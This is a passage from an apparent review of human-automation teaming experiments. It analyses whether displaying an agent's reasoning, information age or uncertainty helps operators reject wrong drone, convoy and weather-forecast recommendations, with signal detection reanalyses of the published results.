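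The displays also differed in how they presented uncertainty. The fullest American displays listed specific things the agent didn't know, while the fullest display in the 2024 drone experiment showed definite scores. Tatasciore and colleagues distinguish statements about uncertain conditions, like those in the American displays, from a rating of the agent's overall confidence. Operators can use a confidence rating to judge how far to trust the advice, and a statement about fog to decide what to look into.

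### Paying to check the agent's advice

The experiments described so far recorded what participants chose, but not how carefully they had checked the aid's advice. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) measured checking directly in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*. Participants again chose the best unmanned vehicle for each mission with help from an imperfect aid. They could verify its advice with a calculator, but each use cost them money. Some participants saw a more transparent display than others. The experiment also varied risk, using financial incentives to make some decisions more important than others.

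Participants with the more transparent display used the calculator less. Their decisions were no more accurate, and their workload was about the same. Participants took longer to decide when more money was at stake, but only with the less transparent display.

When the stakes were higher, participants checked more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice, though they also reported a higher workload. The other factor the researchers varied did not make participants more likely to reject wrong advice.

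This is the most direct evidence that displayed reasoning can hide errors. If it does so because people who see a detailed justification feel less need to check for themselves, independent checking should drop first. Calculator use can reveal such a drop even when the correct-rejection rate stays flat, at least for checks done with a calculator.

Loft and colleagues interpret the drop differently and call the transparent display beneficial, because participants reached the same accuracy faster and with less verification. If the display already gave participants the information they would have got from the calculator, using the calculator would have been a waste.

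The cost-benefit rule for checking, introduced with the convoy example, helps to separate the two interpretations. Under that rule, higher stakes should lead to more checks, and they did. The display changed neither the stakes nor the calculator fee, so it presumably worked through the rule's other two terms: how reliable the agent seems and how likely a check is to find an error. It may have made participants overestimate the agent's reliability, which would be the hiding effect. Or it may have let them find errors by eye, leaving few new ones for the calculator to find, in which case q, the extra chance of catching an error, would actually have fallen.

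An invented example shows what the second interpretation requires. Suppose that with a plain display, participants use the calculator on half of the missions with wrong advice and always catch the error when they do. On the other half, they catch 40% by eye. Overall, they catch 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 70%. With a more transparent display, they use the calculator on only 30% of these missions. To catch 70% overall, they have to catch 57% of the rest by eye. If the calculator is useful and the correct-rejection rate stays level while calculator use falls, the display must be helping participants catch some errors without the calculator.

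The effect of the stakes gives some support to this interpretation. When more money was at risk, participants checked more and caught more errors, which suggests that checking helped. If it did, checking less should have made decisions worse unless something else, most likely the display, made up for it. But higher stakes may also have made people more careful in ways that didn't involve the calculator.

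Overall accuracy doesn't settle the question either. If participants accepted more good advice and also more bad advice, their accuracy could stay the same even though the hiding effect did harm. Participants may also have been using the calculator mainly on decisions they would have got right anyway, in which case giving up those checks would have saved money without affecting accuracy, whatever the display showed.

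A better test would look at missions where the advice was wrong and participants didn't use the calculator. If the display helps people find errors by eye, they should reject more of this advice when the display is more transparent. If it mainly reassures them, they should reject the same amount or less. Eye tracking could also show whether participants compared the display with the map or just read the display.

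Even on the favourable interpretation, the drop in checking could matter outside the laboratory. Reading a display can replace a calculation only if the display reveals the error. When it doesn't, for example because the agent started from false data, an operator who has stopped looking elsewhere won't catch the mistake. A calculator wouldn't help much with false data. Phoning someone at the scene would, but an operator satisfied with the display might not call.

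The penalty for checking makes the experiment somewhat artificial, since a check usually takes operators time and attention instead. It doesn't explain the difference between displays, though, because it applied with every display.

### What makes rejection easy in these experiments

Mercado's agent was right only 62.5% of the time, far less often than an armed force would want from any aid it fielded. People who expect frequent errors have good reason to reject more advice. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier work which found that people become more likely to rely on an aid when its reliability reaches about 70%. Mercado's agent was below that level, so participants may have treated plan A as a suggestion from the start.

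Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how the agent's error rate could affect the share of its wrong recommendations that operators reject. Suppose operators keep the d' of 2.10 from Mercado's fullest display and set their threshold to maximize correct decisions. If three in eight recommendations are wrong, they would reject about 79% of the wrong ones, close to the 81% that participants actually rejected. If one in ten is wrong, they would reject about 50%, and if one in twenty is wrong, about 36%. Their ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones is the same in all three cases, but when errors are rare, they make more correct decisions overall by accepting recommendations they are unsure about.

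Real operators don't set their thresholds this precisely, and they should be more cautious when a mistake could kill someone. But a correct-rejection rate of 81% with an agent that is often wrong is weak evidence of what the rate would be with one that is nearly always right.

Having two plans to choose from also makes it easy to reject a recommendation. Participants who turned down plan A got plan B, which was complete and was always right when plan A was wrong, so a vague doubt about plan A was enough for them to choose the right plan. An operator with no second plan would have to make one, perhaps with little time left, and might accept a doubtful recommendation to avoid the work.

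Chan objects to the same feature for a different reason. Participants could neither change a plan nor reject both, so someone who disliked both had to pick the less bad one. The experiment would then record agreement with plan A, or a rejection of it, that the participant didn't mean. Forced choice could therefore raise or lower the correct-rejection rate, although the ready-made alternative probably raised it.

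Most participants in this research also weren't military operators. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that 12 of the 17 experiments in their review used people without expertise in the task, typically students or local residents. These people have little background knowledge to check the agent's reasoning against. An experienced officer might notice a missing factor without any message, but might also have learned from long use that the software is usually right.

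Finally, Mercado and colleagues gave participants the evidence they needed. Participants knew that the messages would contain extra information, and they received them whether or not they suspected the agent. They still had to pick out the relevant information and apply it, but they didn't have to decide whether to look for it. In Loft's experiment, participants had to make that decision and give something up in order to check, and those with the more transparent display checked less often. The two results are therefore compatible, because a display can help people use evidence they already have while making them less willing to seek more.

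## Experiments on rerouting a convoy

In both American drone experiments, people caught the most errors with the fullest display, but two convoy experiments from the US Army Research Laboratory suggest that an agent can show too much. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that people accepted far fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave its reason, but that number rose again when the agent also gave the age of its information.

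Each participant led a convoy of their own vehicle, a ground robot and a drone along a planned route through a simulated town. Icons on a map marked possible hazards, such as fog, a sniper or a roadside bomb. When the convoy came near one, an agent called RoboLeader recommended leaving the planned route, and the participant either accepted or kept to the plan. In both experiments, participants completed three half-hour missions with six recommendations each, and two of every six were wrong.

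Participants could tell which recommendations were wrong from their commander's text messages, which reported whether a hazard was real or had cleared. If it had cleared, the planned route was safe and the participant should have rejected the detour. As in Mercado's experiment, the agent was wrong because it lacked information the participant had received. But this information was easy to miss, because a message arrived about every 30 seconds and some were meant for other units. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer 18 questions per mission. The simulation paused while they chose a route, so they didn't have to rush that decision.

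Wright and colleagues gave each participant one of three kinds of message from the agent. The first contained only the recommendation. The second added the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third also included how long ago the agent had received the report, such as one hour. No message included a projection or a statement of confidence, so the experiments mainly test SAT level 2.

In Experiment 1, the map showed hazards only on the planned route. In Experiment 2, it also showed hazards on the detour, and the messages that included reasons listed every hazard on both routes, each with a weight of high, medium or low. Each experiment had 60 participants, 20 per kind of message, with an average age of 21.

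Wright and colleagues call the acceptance of wrong advice "complacent behavior", so their complacency score is a count of misuse, from 0 to 6. The score can't show why people accepted the advice, although its name suggests that they weren't thinking hard enough. The rates in the table come from the average counts, and d' and c are approximate for the same reason as before.

| Experiment and message | Wrong advice accepted, of 6 | Correct-rejection rate | Hit rate | Overall accuracy | d' | c |
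|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 78% | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| 1: with reason | 1.14 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 87% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| 1: with reason and age | 2.65 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 82% | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| 2: recommendation only | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 73% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 2: with reasons | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 74% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 2: with reasons and ages | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 74% | 1.3 | 0.0 |

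### What giving a reason did

In Experiment 1, participants who saw only the recommendation accepted slightly more than half of the wrong advice, while those who also saw a reason accepted about a fifth of it (t(29.9) = −3.63, p = .001). The correct-rejection rate was 35 percentage points higher in the group that saw a reason (95% confidence interval about 15 to 55), and even a 15-point increase would be useful.

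The hit rate hardly changed. This is the reverse of the Western Australian drone experiments, where reasoning usually raised hits and left correct rejections about the same. The difference may be partly because convoy participants had more room to improve at rejecting bad advice. With the bare recommendation, they already accepted 93% of good advice but rejected only 46% of bad advice, much less than participants rejected with the sparse display in the 2024 drone experiment.

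Overall accuracy alone is much less convincing evidence. It rose from 78% to 87%, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = .053).

### Missing information or missing attention

Wright and colleagues began by asking why operators accept an agent's wrong advice, a question earlier RoboLeader studies had left open. Operators might know too little to overrule the agent with confidence, or supervising an agent might leave them detached from the task.

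Experiment 1 gives some support to the second explanation. Every participant received all the information needed to route the convoy correctly, whichever message they saw. The agent's reason mostly repeated what the map showed, since a fog icon was there whether or not the agent mentioned fog. If a few redundant words can prevent most misuse, people probably weren't missing a fact about the road. The reason may have reminded them of the commander's message about the same hazard.

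But the reason did add one piece of information, which was why the agent wanted to change the route. Suppose the commander has written that the fog has cleared, and the agent then recommends a detour without explaining why. The participant might suspect that the agent knows about another hazard, such as a sniper. If the agent gives fog as its reason, the participant knows that the recommendation rests on a hazard that no longer exists. The experiment can't separate the effect of this information from the effect of the reminder.

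Accepting the advice was also a reasonable choice for someone in doubt. In Experiment 1, Wright and colleagues told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the planned route, and the map showed nothing against it. A participant who had missed the commander's message could therefore accept the detour without putting the convoy in more danger, so some of what Wright and colleagues counted as complacency may have been caution. An operator whose agent proposes a more dangerous road would have a stronger reason to check, and the 54% misuse rate with the bare recommendation may not apply there.

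### When the map showed both routes

Experiment 2 also showed participants the hazards on the detour, which Experiment 1 had not. When the agent gave no reasoning, participants accepted about one of its six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.25 in Experiment 1 (p < .001). Wright and colleagues take this as strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings can reduce complacency even when the agent explains nothing.

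The extra information in Experiment 2, however, seems to have made participants who saw only the recommendation more willing to reject advice, without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. They rejected an average of 3.75 of the 12 correct recommendations, up from 0.85 in Experiment 1. Their sensitivity (d') was about the same in both experiments, but their response bias (c) moved from −0.8 to 0.2.

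The layout may have caused this. Participants saw two pieces of information about the detour and only one about the planned route, according to Wright's (2016) doctoral dissertation on the same two experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*. Because the task was to decide whether to reject the agent's suggestion, this gave them more grounds for rejecting it. Wright therefore warns against treating the comparison between experiments as a test of the effect of the amount of information alone.

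Adding the agent's reasons in Experiment 2 had almost no effect on participants' performance. Without reasons, they already rejected 83% of the wrong recommendations, which left less room for improvement than in Experiment 1. But they accepted only 69% of the correct ones, and reasons didn't raise that rate either. Overall accuracy stayed at about 74%, not far above the 67% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation.

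The reasons may have been harder to use in Experiment 2. In Experiment 1, participants could refute the agent's only reason with a single message from the commander. In Experiment 2, they had to compare hazards on two roads, and they couldn't tell from a list of weights whether the agent had weighed those hazards correctly. Fok and Weld describe this difficulty with comparing options.

Another problem is that the groups in Experiment 2 were unbalanced, which could have hidden a real benefit of giving reasons. Before the missions, participants filled in a questionnaire that measures "complacency potential", a person's general tendency to rely on automation uncritically. People who scored above the median caught fewer errors (F(1,54) = 7.51, p = .008). By chance, 15 of the 20 people who saw reasons without ages were above the median, compared with 8 of the 20 who saw only the recommendation.

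### How certain the reversal is

In Experiment 1, adding the age of the information raised misuse from 1.14 to 2.65 of the six wrong recommendations (t(29.5) = 2.55, p = .016). The correct-rejection rate fell by 25 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 45, so the reversal could be a serious problem or a minor one. Wright and colleagues planned three comparisons of this kind, so a strict correction would require p < .0167, which this result only just meets.

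Wright and colleagues write that complacency returned to nearly the level of the group that saw no reasoning. The averages look similar, at 2.65 wrong acceptances with the fullest message and 3.25 with no reasoning, but with groups of 20 the comparison is very imprecise. The true difference could range from about two fewer wrong acceptances with the fullest message to almost one more, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fullest message was better than no reasoning.

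Individual results also varied widely, which the averages don't show. Six of the 20 participants who saw the fullest message made all 18 decisions correctly, as many as in the other two groups combined, but two others accepted every wrong recommendation. In the group that saw only the recommendation, six people accepted every wrong one and only two caught them all. The age of the information therefore affected some people much more than others.

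In Experiment 2, misuse again rose when the message included ages, from 0.90 to 1.50, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The interval for the change in the correct-rejection rate, calculated from the group averages, runs from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 4. This is compatible with no reversal or with one almost as large as in Experiment 1. Averaging the two experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a fall of about 15 points, with an interval from 4 to 26. That average is only a rough guide, because the messages in the two experiments were quite different.

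Wright and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the fullest message appeared to encourage complacency in Experiment 2 too, citing reduced performance and shorter decision times. The evidence of reduced performance is weak, because the rise in misuse could easily be due to chance and overall accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher with the fullest message than with the others.

### Whether people read the reasoning

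The evidence on decision times is also mixed. Wright and colleagues expected people to take longer when they had more to read, so they treated quick decisions as a possible sign of complacency. In Experiment 1, participants given wrong advice took an average of 7.6 seconds with the bare recommendation, 7.2 with a reason and 7.9 with a reason and its age. These differences weren't significant. The messages differed by only a few words, so the times can't show whether people read them. The large change in choices is better evidence that many people read the reason.

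When participants accepted wrong advice, those who saw a reason without its age decided fastest, taking 6.1 seconds compared with about 8 seconds in each of the other groups. This group also made the fewest errors, so speed does not seem to be a reliable sign of complacency. The group was probably faster because only 11 people in it made any such errors, and the few errors that remained were mostly hasty ones.

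When shown the fullest message, participants took about as long to accept wrong advice (7.9 seconds) as to reject it (8.1 seconds), so they don't seem to have accepted it without thinking. They may have considered the advice and reached the wrong conclusion.

The messages with reasons were much longer in Experiment 2, and participants averaged 12.5 seconds per decision with reasons, compared with 10.9 without them. The difference wasn't statistically significant across all decisions, but it was for decisions to accept good advice (p = .018). Adding ages to the reasons didn't increase the average further, so participants may have read the ages very quickly or skipped them.

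Whether people in Experiment 2 accepted wrong advice faster with the fullest message depends on which of Wright and colleagues' tables one uses. One table gives 12.4 seconds for these decisions, compared with 14.4 for the group that saw reasons without ages. Another gives 15.7 seconds, which makes the group with the fullest message the slowest. The 15.7-second figure has a much larger spread, so one of the analyses may have excluded a few very long times. The two tables point in opposite directions, so these times are weak evidence for complacency.

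Wright and colleagues used eye tracking to measure workload, though it could also have settled whether participants read the agent's reasoning. They averaged pupil size and the number and length of fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one point) over whole missions, so a participant who ignored the reasoning could have had the same averages as one who studied it. They don't report how long participants looked at the agent's messages, or how often they looked from those messages to the commander's.

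### Overload, ambiguity or differences between people

In Experiment 1, the fullest message added only a label and a number of hours, so it is unlikely to have begun to overwhelm participants, though Wright and colleagues suggest it did. Workload ratings and eye measures didn't differ significantly between groups. If anything, participants with the fullest message felt less rushed and less frustrated than the others. They also answered more questions about the convoy's surroundings correctly than participants who saw a reason without its age.

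That last result could reflect a different attention problem, in which participants watched the street more closely and spent less effort on the route, perhaps because the message made the agent seem more trustworthy. They rated their trust in the agent at 62 on a scale from 12 to 84, compared with 54 for those who saw the reason alone (p = .029). Unlike in Mercado's experiment, trust was lowest in the group that caught the most errors, so a high trust rating is a poor indicator of whether people are catching mistakes.

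Overload is more plausible in Experiment 2, where the fullest message listed several hazards with a weight and an age for each. Participants who saw it spotted an average of 40 threats in the camera feeds, compared with 48 for those who saw reasons without ages (p = .052). But their pupils and workload ratings showed no extra strain. Experiment 2 therefore provides the best evidence of overload, although the reversal itself is uncertain in that experiment.

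Ambiguity explains the results of Experiment 1 better, because Wright and colleagues told participants what the age meant but not how to use it. Suppose the agent recommends a detour because of fog reported an hour ago, and the commander has written that the fog has cleared. One participant may decide that the commander's message is newer and reject the detour. Another may see a recent report and wonder whether the fog has come back. Since the detour was supposed to be at least as safe, the second participant would probably accept it. Ambiguity would also explain why some people did perfectly with the fullest message while others accepted nearly everything.

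However, Wright and colleagues didn't ask participants how they interpreted a report's age, so ambiguity remains an after-the-fact explanation. The age could also mislead people without confusing them, if they took a recent report as a sign that the agent was well informed.

Individual differences mattered, but not consistently. In Experiment 1, people who were good at mentally rotating objects made better route decisions when they saw a reason without its age, but not with the other messages. Complacency potential made no difference in Experiment 1 but did in Experiment 2, where the mental rotation test no longer predicted route decisions. In one analysis of Experiment 2, people with a larger working memory accepted less wrong advice, but there was no effect on correct rejections when participants were split into high and low scorers. Wright and colleagues tested many traits in small groups,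 so some of these findings are probably due to chance.

Differences between people could also explain part of the reversal, because each person saw only one kind of message. If the group with the fullest message by chance had a few more people who accept almost any advice, its average would have been higher whatever the message contained. Giving the same people all three messages would reduce this problem. To test for ambiguity, researchers could tell half of them to trust whichever report is newer. If misuse then fell in that half, the cause would be how people interpreted a report's age, and a designer could fix it by adding a line of training or by having the display mark reports that the commander has since overruled.

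## When the agent is more or less reliable

The agents in the American drone and convoy experiments were wrong at least a third of the time, and showing an agent's reasoning may help less when the agent is more reliable. If people check selectively, as the cost-benefit rule implies, they should miss a larger share of a more reliable agent's errors and gain less from seeing its reasoning. Testing this requires varying both the agent's reliability and whether its reasoning is displayed. Gegoff and colleagues did this in 2023 and knew of only two earlier studies that had.

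In one experiment, 193 students and local residents each received 120 drone missions. About half had an aid that was 90% reliable, and the rest had one that was 65% reliable. Within each group, some saw a medium amount of the aid's reasoning and others saw a high amount. Nobody saw a recommendation without reasoning, because earlier studies had consistently found poor results with such displays. The experiment therefore tests whether more reasoning is better than less, but it can't show whether reasoning is better than none.

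Participants didn't know the exact reliability. The instructions described one aid as "only reasonably reliable" and the other as "highly reliable" but not perfect. Participants learned after every mission whether the advice had been right.

### A mission with a missing storm

In each mission, participants compared two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could discover them. Lower scores were better. Each criterion had a weight, and the better vehicle was the one that won the criteria with the larger combined weight. The map showed each vehicle's starting scores and four hazards, which mattered only if they lay on a vehicle's route. Participants had 60 seconds to decide.

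The figures in this table are invented but follow the rules of the task.

| Criterion | Weight | Drone 1, aid's score | Drone 1, true score | Drone 2, aid's score (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 45% | 20 | 30 | 26 |
| Discoverability | 45% | 40 | 40 | 34 |
| Fuel use | 10% | 34 | 34 | 38 |

A storm on drone 1's route adds 10 minutes to its travel time, and a headwind on drone 2's route adds 8 to its fuel use. The aid accounts for the headwind but not the storm. By its figures, drone 1 is better on time and fuel, which together make up 55% of the weight, so it recommends drone 1. In fact, drone 2 is better on time and discoverability, which together make up 90%.

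The medium display shows only the final scores, as bars. To find the error, a participant has to take drone 1's starting time from the map, add 10 for the storm, and notice that the bar still shows 20. The high display also has a headwind symbol and "+8" at drone 2's fuel bar, but no symbol at drone 1's time bar. Someone who has seen the storm on the map can notice the missing symbol without arithmetic. But the high display also puts a green outline around whichever bar the aid scored as better, so in this mission it highlights the wrong drone's travel time.

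Participants had to say which vehicle to send and whether the aid's information was accurate. If the storm had added only 4 minutes, drone 1 would still have been faster, so the right answer would have been to accept the advice but mark the information as inaccurate. Tatasciore and colleagues explain that harmless errors like this discourage people from rejecting a recommendation as soon as they notice any mistake.

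The "80% reliable" aid in Tatasciore's 2025 experiments made a harmless error on a tenth of the missions where it recommended the right vehicle, so it would be 72% reliable under Gegoff's definition.

### Accepting good advice

The high display raised the average hit rate to 0.94, from 0.88 with the medium display, and most of the gain came from people with the unreliable aid. With the medium display, the hit rate was significantly lower for the unreliable aid than for the reliable one (t(59.6) = 5.17, p < .001), but with the high display the difference was small and not significant. The published averages and test statistics imply a hit rate of about 0.84 for the group with the unreliable aid and the medium display, and between about 0.92 and 0.95 for each of the other three groups.

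Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency removed the extra disuse that comes with an unreliable aid. They believe the high-transparency display let people judge each recommendation on its merits instead of having to rely on the aid's record.

That is plausible, but to score a hit in this experiment, participants also had to judge the aid's information correctly, so some of the apparent disuse may be mislabelling. The unreliable aid presumably also made more harmless errors, which gave its users more chances to mislabel.

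The effects were the same or stronger in a second analysis of only the 90 missions that were identical for both aids, so a different mix of missions can't explain the result. Mislabelling could still explain some of it, because people who expect errors may call accurate information inaccurate and still send the right drone.

### Rejecting bad advice

The high display did much less for correct rejections. The figure marked "about" in the table is calculated from the test statistics.

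| Correct-rejection rate | 65% reliable aid | 90% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|
| Medium display | about 0.67 | 0.67 |
| High display | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The display made no significant difference when averaged over both aids (F < 1), and reliability made no significant difference when averaged over both displays (p = .11). Gegoff and colleagues still conclude that transparency did not protect people from the misuse that comes with a reliable aid.

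They base this on a comparison they planned in advance. Among people with the high display, those with the reliable aid caught 65% of wrong recommendations and those with the unreliable aid caught 76% (t(72.4) = 2.10). The reported p value of .02 matches a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test gives about .04, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 21 percentage points. This is some, but not strong, evidence that people with the high display missed a larger share of the reliable aid's errors than of the unreliable aid's.

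The conclusion about misuse also depends on a difference that the experiment didn't find. With the medium display, people caught about the same share of errors from both aids, so there was no extra misuse for a better display to remove. The gap between the aids appeared only with the high display. It was an estimated 11 or so points larger there than with the medium display, but the interval runs from about 3 points smaller to 25 points larger, and the interaction test was not significant (p = .12).

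The columns of the table suggest a different interpretation. With the unreliable aid, people who had the high display caught about nine percentage points more of the errors, while with the reliable aid they caught two points fewer. Selective checking would produce this pattern, but the same interaction test applies to it, so it is only a hint.

The result for the reliable aid is especially imprecise. Its information was inaccurate on only 12 of the 120 missions, so each participant saw at most 12 wrong recommendations, and individual catch rates varied widely. The two-point difference between displays has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, so the high display could have had a benefit or harm large enough to matter that went undetected.

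### Less checking or more benefit of the doubt

Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the high display less closely when the aid was reliable. Correct decisions were faster with the reliable aid (14.3 seconds, versus 17.2 with the unreliable one) and with the high display (13.5 seconds, versus 18.0 with the medium one). But these averages exclude every mission on which someone accepted a wrong recommendation, so they don't show whether people rushed when they missed an error.

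People could also have checked both aids equally carefully but accepted the reliable one's recommendations more readily when they were unsure. In signal detection terms, only their threshold would have moved. The usual test is to calculate c, but Gegoff's stricter definition of a hit rules that out.

The experiment offers little evidence that a polished display hides errors by making people trust the aid more. Trust did not differ significantly between displays, although it did in the same laboratory's 2025 experiment. Average trust was 3.14 out of 5 for the reliable aid and 2.30 for the unreliable one. People found the high display easier to use and reported a lower workload with it, so they may have relied on it because it was convenient.

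Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants ignored the extra information or looked at it and didn't understand it. They suggest tracking participants' eye movements, or covering each part of the display until a participant chooses to uncover it.

### How many errors slip through

A lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean operators accept more errors. Suppose two agents each make 100 recommendations. The less reliable agent makes 35 errors and the more reliable one makes 10, and operators catch them at the rates Gegoff and colleagues found.

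| Agent and display | Wrong recommendations | Share caught | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% reliable, medium display | 35 | 0.67 | 11.6 |
| 65% reliable, high display | 35 | 0.76 | 8.4 |
| 90% reliable, medium display | 10 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 90% reliable, high display | 10 | 0.65 | 3.5 |

With the high display, about 8 wrong recommendations slip through from the less reliable agent and 3.5 from the more reliable one, even though operators catch a smaller share of the latter's errors. The catch rate for the more reliable agent would have to fall to 16% before its operators accepted as many wrong recommendations. (The real numbers in the experiment were lower, because some of the aid's errors were harmless.)

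Someone choosing between two agents should therefore compare how many errors operators accept from each, and how serious those errors are. If the army already has an agent and is only choosing a display for it, it should compare catch rates, because the display doesn't change how often the agent is wrong.

If an agent becomes less reliable, perhaps because it is now working in unfamiliar terrain, the habits people formed when it was reliable let more errors through. If it starts to err 35 times in 100 and its operators still catch only 65% of the errors, they miss about 12. Operators who had learned to expect that many errors would miss about 8. People do sometimes adjust. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) found that people in a ship-collision task followed an aid less on harder problems, where it was less reliable.

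### A swarm and a robot soldier

One of the two earlier studies, in which one person supervised a group of drones called a swarm, found that transparency helped about equally at both levels of reliability. *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) describes missions in which the swarm searched for targets and recommended whether to collect each one. When the swarm was more reliable, the 32 participants accepted more of its correct recommendations but rejected fewer of its wrong ones.

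The same researchers examined transparency in *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, also with 32 participants. As Gegoff and colleagues summarise it, the swarm was right 70% or 90% of the time, and people worked both with and without the transparent display. With the more reliable swarm, people accepted more advice without verifying it, a drop in checking that Gegoff and colleagues could only infer. Transparency made people's use of the advice more accurate, and this benefit didn't differ significantly between the two reliability levels, but a study this small could easily have missed a moderate difference.

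Hussein and colleagues also distinguished two sources of trust. People tended to reject less of the swarm's wrong advice when they trusted it because it was reliable, and more when their trust came from its transparency. These are correlations, so they don't show that either kind of trust changed what people did. The researchers nonetheless concluded that people in the decision loop need transparency, especially when the swarm is highly reliable.

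The second earlier study can't show whether people catch errors, because participants had no advice to accept or reject. In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020), people watched a simulated squad of soldiers and a small robot cross a training course while looking out for targets. The robot was right either 100% or 67% of the time. Neither its reliability nor its transparency affected how many targets people found, their workload or their awareness of the situation.

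The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) is more informative about how people judge reliability. The robot always gave the reasons for its actions and the outcome it expected, and on some runs it also displayed its underlying logic. After seeing it make a mistake, people rated it less reliable even if it made no more mistakes, and the ratings recovered only slowly. Displaying the logic didn't prevent this.

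One visible mistake could therefore keep operators checking for some time, though it could also lead them to reject good advice.

### When the display can't reveal the error

Participants in Gegoff's study could spot all of the agent's errors by comparing the display with the map. Short's (2026) master's thesis at Colorado State University, *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, also tested errors that the display couldn't reveal. Participants advised a school whether to close because of snow, under a rule to close for six inches or more. They received forecasts that pointed to the right decision either 70% or 90% of the time.

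Each participant saw ten forecasts without the weather data they were based on and ten with it. The data were symbols for temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map of the storm and the wind direction. Participants should have expected more snow when more of these four signs pointed to heavy snow, but nobody told them how many inches each combination meant.

In the first experiment, with 208 participants, the data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. The display couldn't expose the mistake, as with the false data in the convoy example. In the second experiment, with 163 participants, the data matched the snow that actually fell, so a wrong forecast conflicted with its own data, as if the software had miscalculated.

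Short doesn't report correct-rejection rates, but the other results suggest how they changed. In the first experiment, people followed the forecast about as often with the data as without, yet their decisions were less accurate with the data (z = −3.71, p < .001). This implies that they rejected fewer wrong forecasts and more right ones when they had the data. We would expect this if people found a wrong forecast more convincing when the data agreed with it.

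But the forecasts shown with data were different from those shown without, which may explain part of the drop. People were least willing to follow forecasts of exactly six inches, the threshold for closing. Two of the three six-inch forecasts shown without data were wrong, compared with one of the four shown with data. People who doubted these forecasts would therefore have been right more often without the data, even if the display itself had no effect.

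The second experiment used the same forecasts and outcomes, so comparing the two experiments largely removes this problem. In the second experiment, showing the data made people follow the forecast less (z = −4.82, p < .001) and didn't reduce accuracy (z = 1.05, p = .29). Short found no significant difference in accuracy between the two experiments (p = .07). It is more relevant to compare the effect of showing the data in each experiment, and the published coefficients imply that these effects differed (z of about 3.2).

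Compared with the first experiment, showing the data led people to reject more forecasts and made their decisions more accurate. Accuracy could improve only if more than half of the additional rejections were of wrong forecasts. Data that could contradict the forecast seem to have helped people catch errors, at least compared with data that always agreed with it. Short didn't randomly assign participants to one experiment or the other, so this comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment.

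Even the more useful data didn't make people more accurate than the software. Participants with the 90% reliable forecasts would have been more accurate if they had followed every forecast. Several participants said they found the data confusing, and a clearer display might have helped them more.

In both experiments, more than three quarters of participants still preferred the forecasts that came with data, and more than half thought those forecasts were more accurate, although both kinds were equally accurate. The data also raised trust in individual forecasts in the first experiment, where participants couldn't use the data to spot any individual error. But they didn't follow the forecasts more often, so the extra trust may have had little effect on their decisions.

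Short concludes that transparency is unnecessary when an agent is highly reliable, which is nearly the opposite of what Hussein and colleagues recommend. Short bases this mainly on trust, overall accuracy and how often people followed the forecast. None of these measures how often people caught wrong forecasts, and each person given the 90% reliable forecasts saw only two wrong ones.

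## When time is short or other tasks compete

People usually have to make a comparison to reject bad advice, but not to accept it. A short deadline should therefore make them miss more of the agent's errors, unless the display speeds up the comparison enough to make up for the lost time.

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, tested this with the drone task. Participants used a low- or high-transparency display to decide whether to accept the aid's choice of vehicle. They made each decision after 25 or 12 seconds.

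Participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload under the shorter time limit of 12 seconds. The high-transparency display made them more accurate overall, and they trusted the aid more and found it easier to use. But it didn't reduce the harm done by the shorter limit.

That harm apparently included missed errors. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, report that Tatasciore and Loft's participants detected fewer of the aid's errors under high time pressure. The fuller display probably did little to offset this. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled this experiment with five others, the fuller display raised sensitivity and hits but not correct rejections of the aid's wrong advice. However, the pooled result averages across both time limits and all six experiments, so it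 could hide an effect at one of the limits.

### Helping under pressure and cancelling its harm

A display can help people who are short of time without reducing the harm that time pressure does. The invented figures below show three possible results of an experiment like this, as percentages of correct decisions.

| Possible result (all figures invented) | Sparse display, 25 s | Full display, 25 s | Sparse display, 12 s | Full display, 12 s | Cost of the shorter limit with the full display |
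|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit holds | 80 | 86 | 72 | 78 | 8 points |
| Benefit grows | 80 | 86 | 72 | 86 | None |
| Benefit shrinks | 80 | 86 | 72 | 74 | 12 points |

With the sparse display, people score eight points lower at the shorter limit of 12 seconds in every case. If the full display's benefit is the same at both limits, it adds six points at each, and scores with it also drop by eight points at the shorter limit. The full display offsets some or all of that drop only if its benefit grows when time is short. If the benefit shrinks, people with the full display still score slightly higher at 12 seconds than people with the sparse one, but their scores drop by more than eight points.

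Tatasciore and Loft found a benefit overall and no sign that it grew at 12 seconds, so it may have stayed the same or shrunk. They conclude that time pressure can affect how people process highly transparent information, which is consistent with either result.

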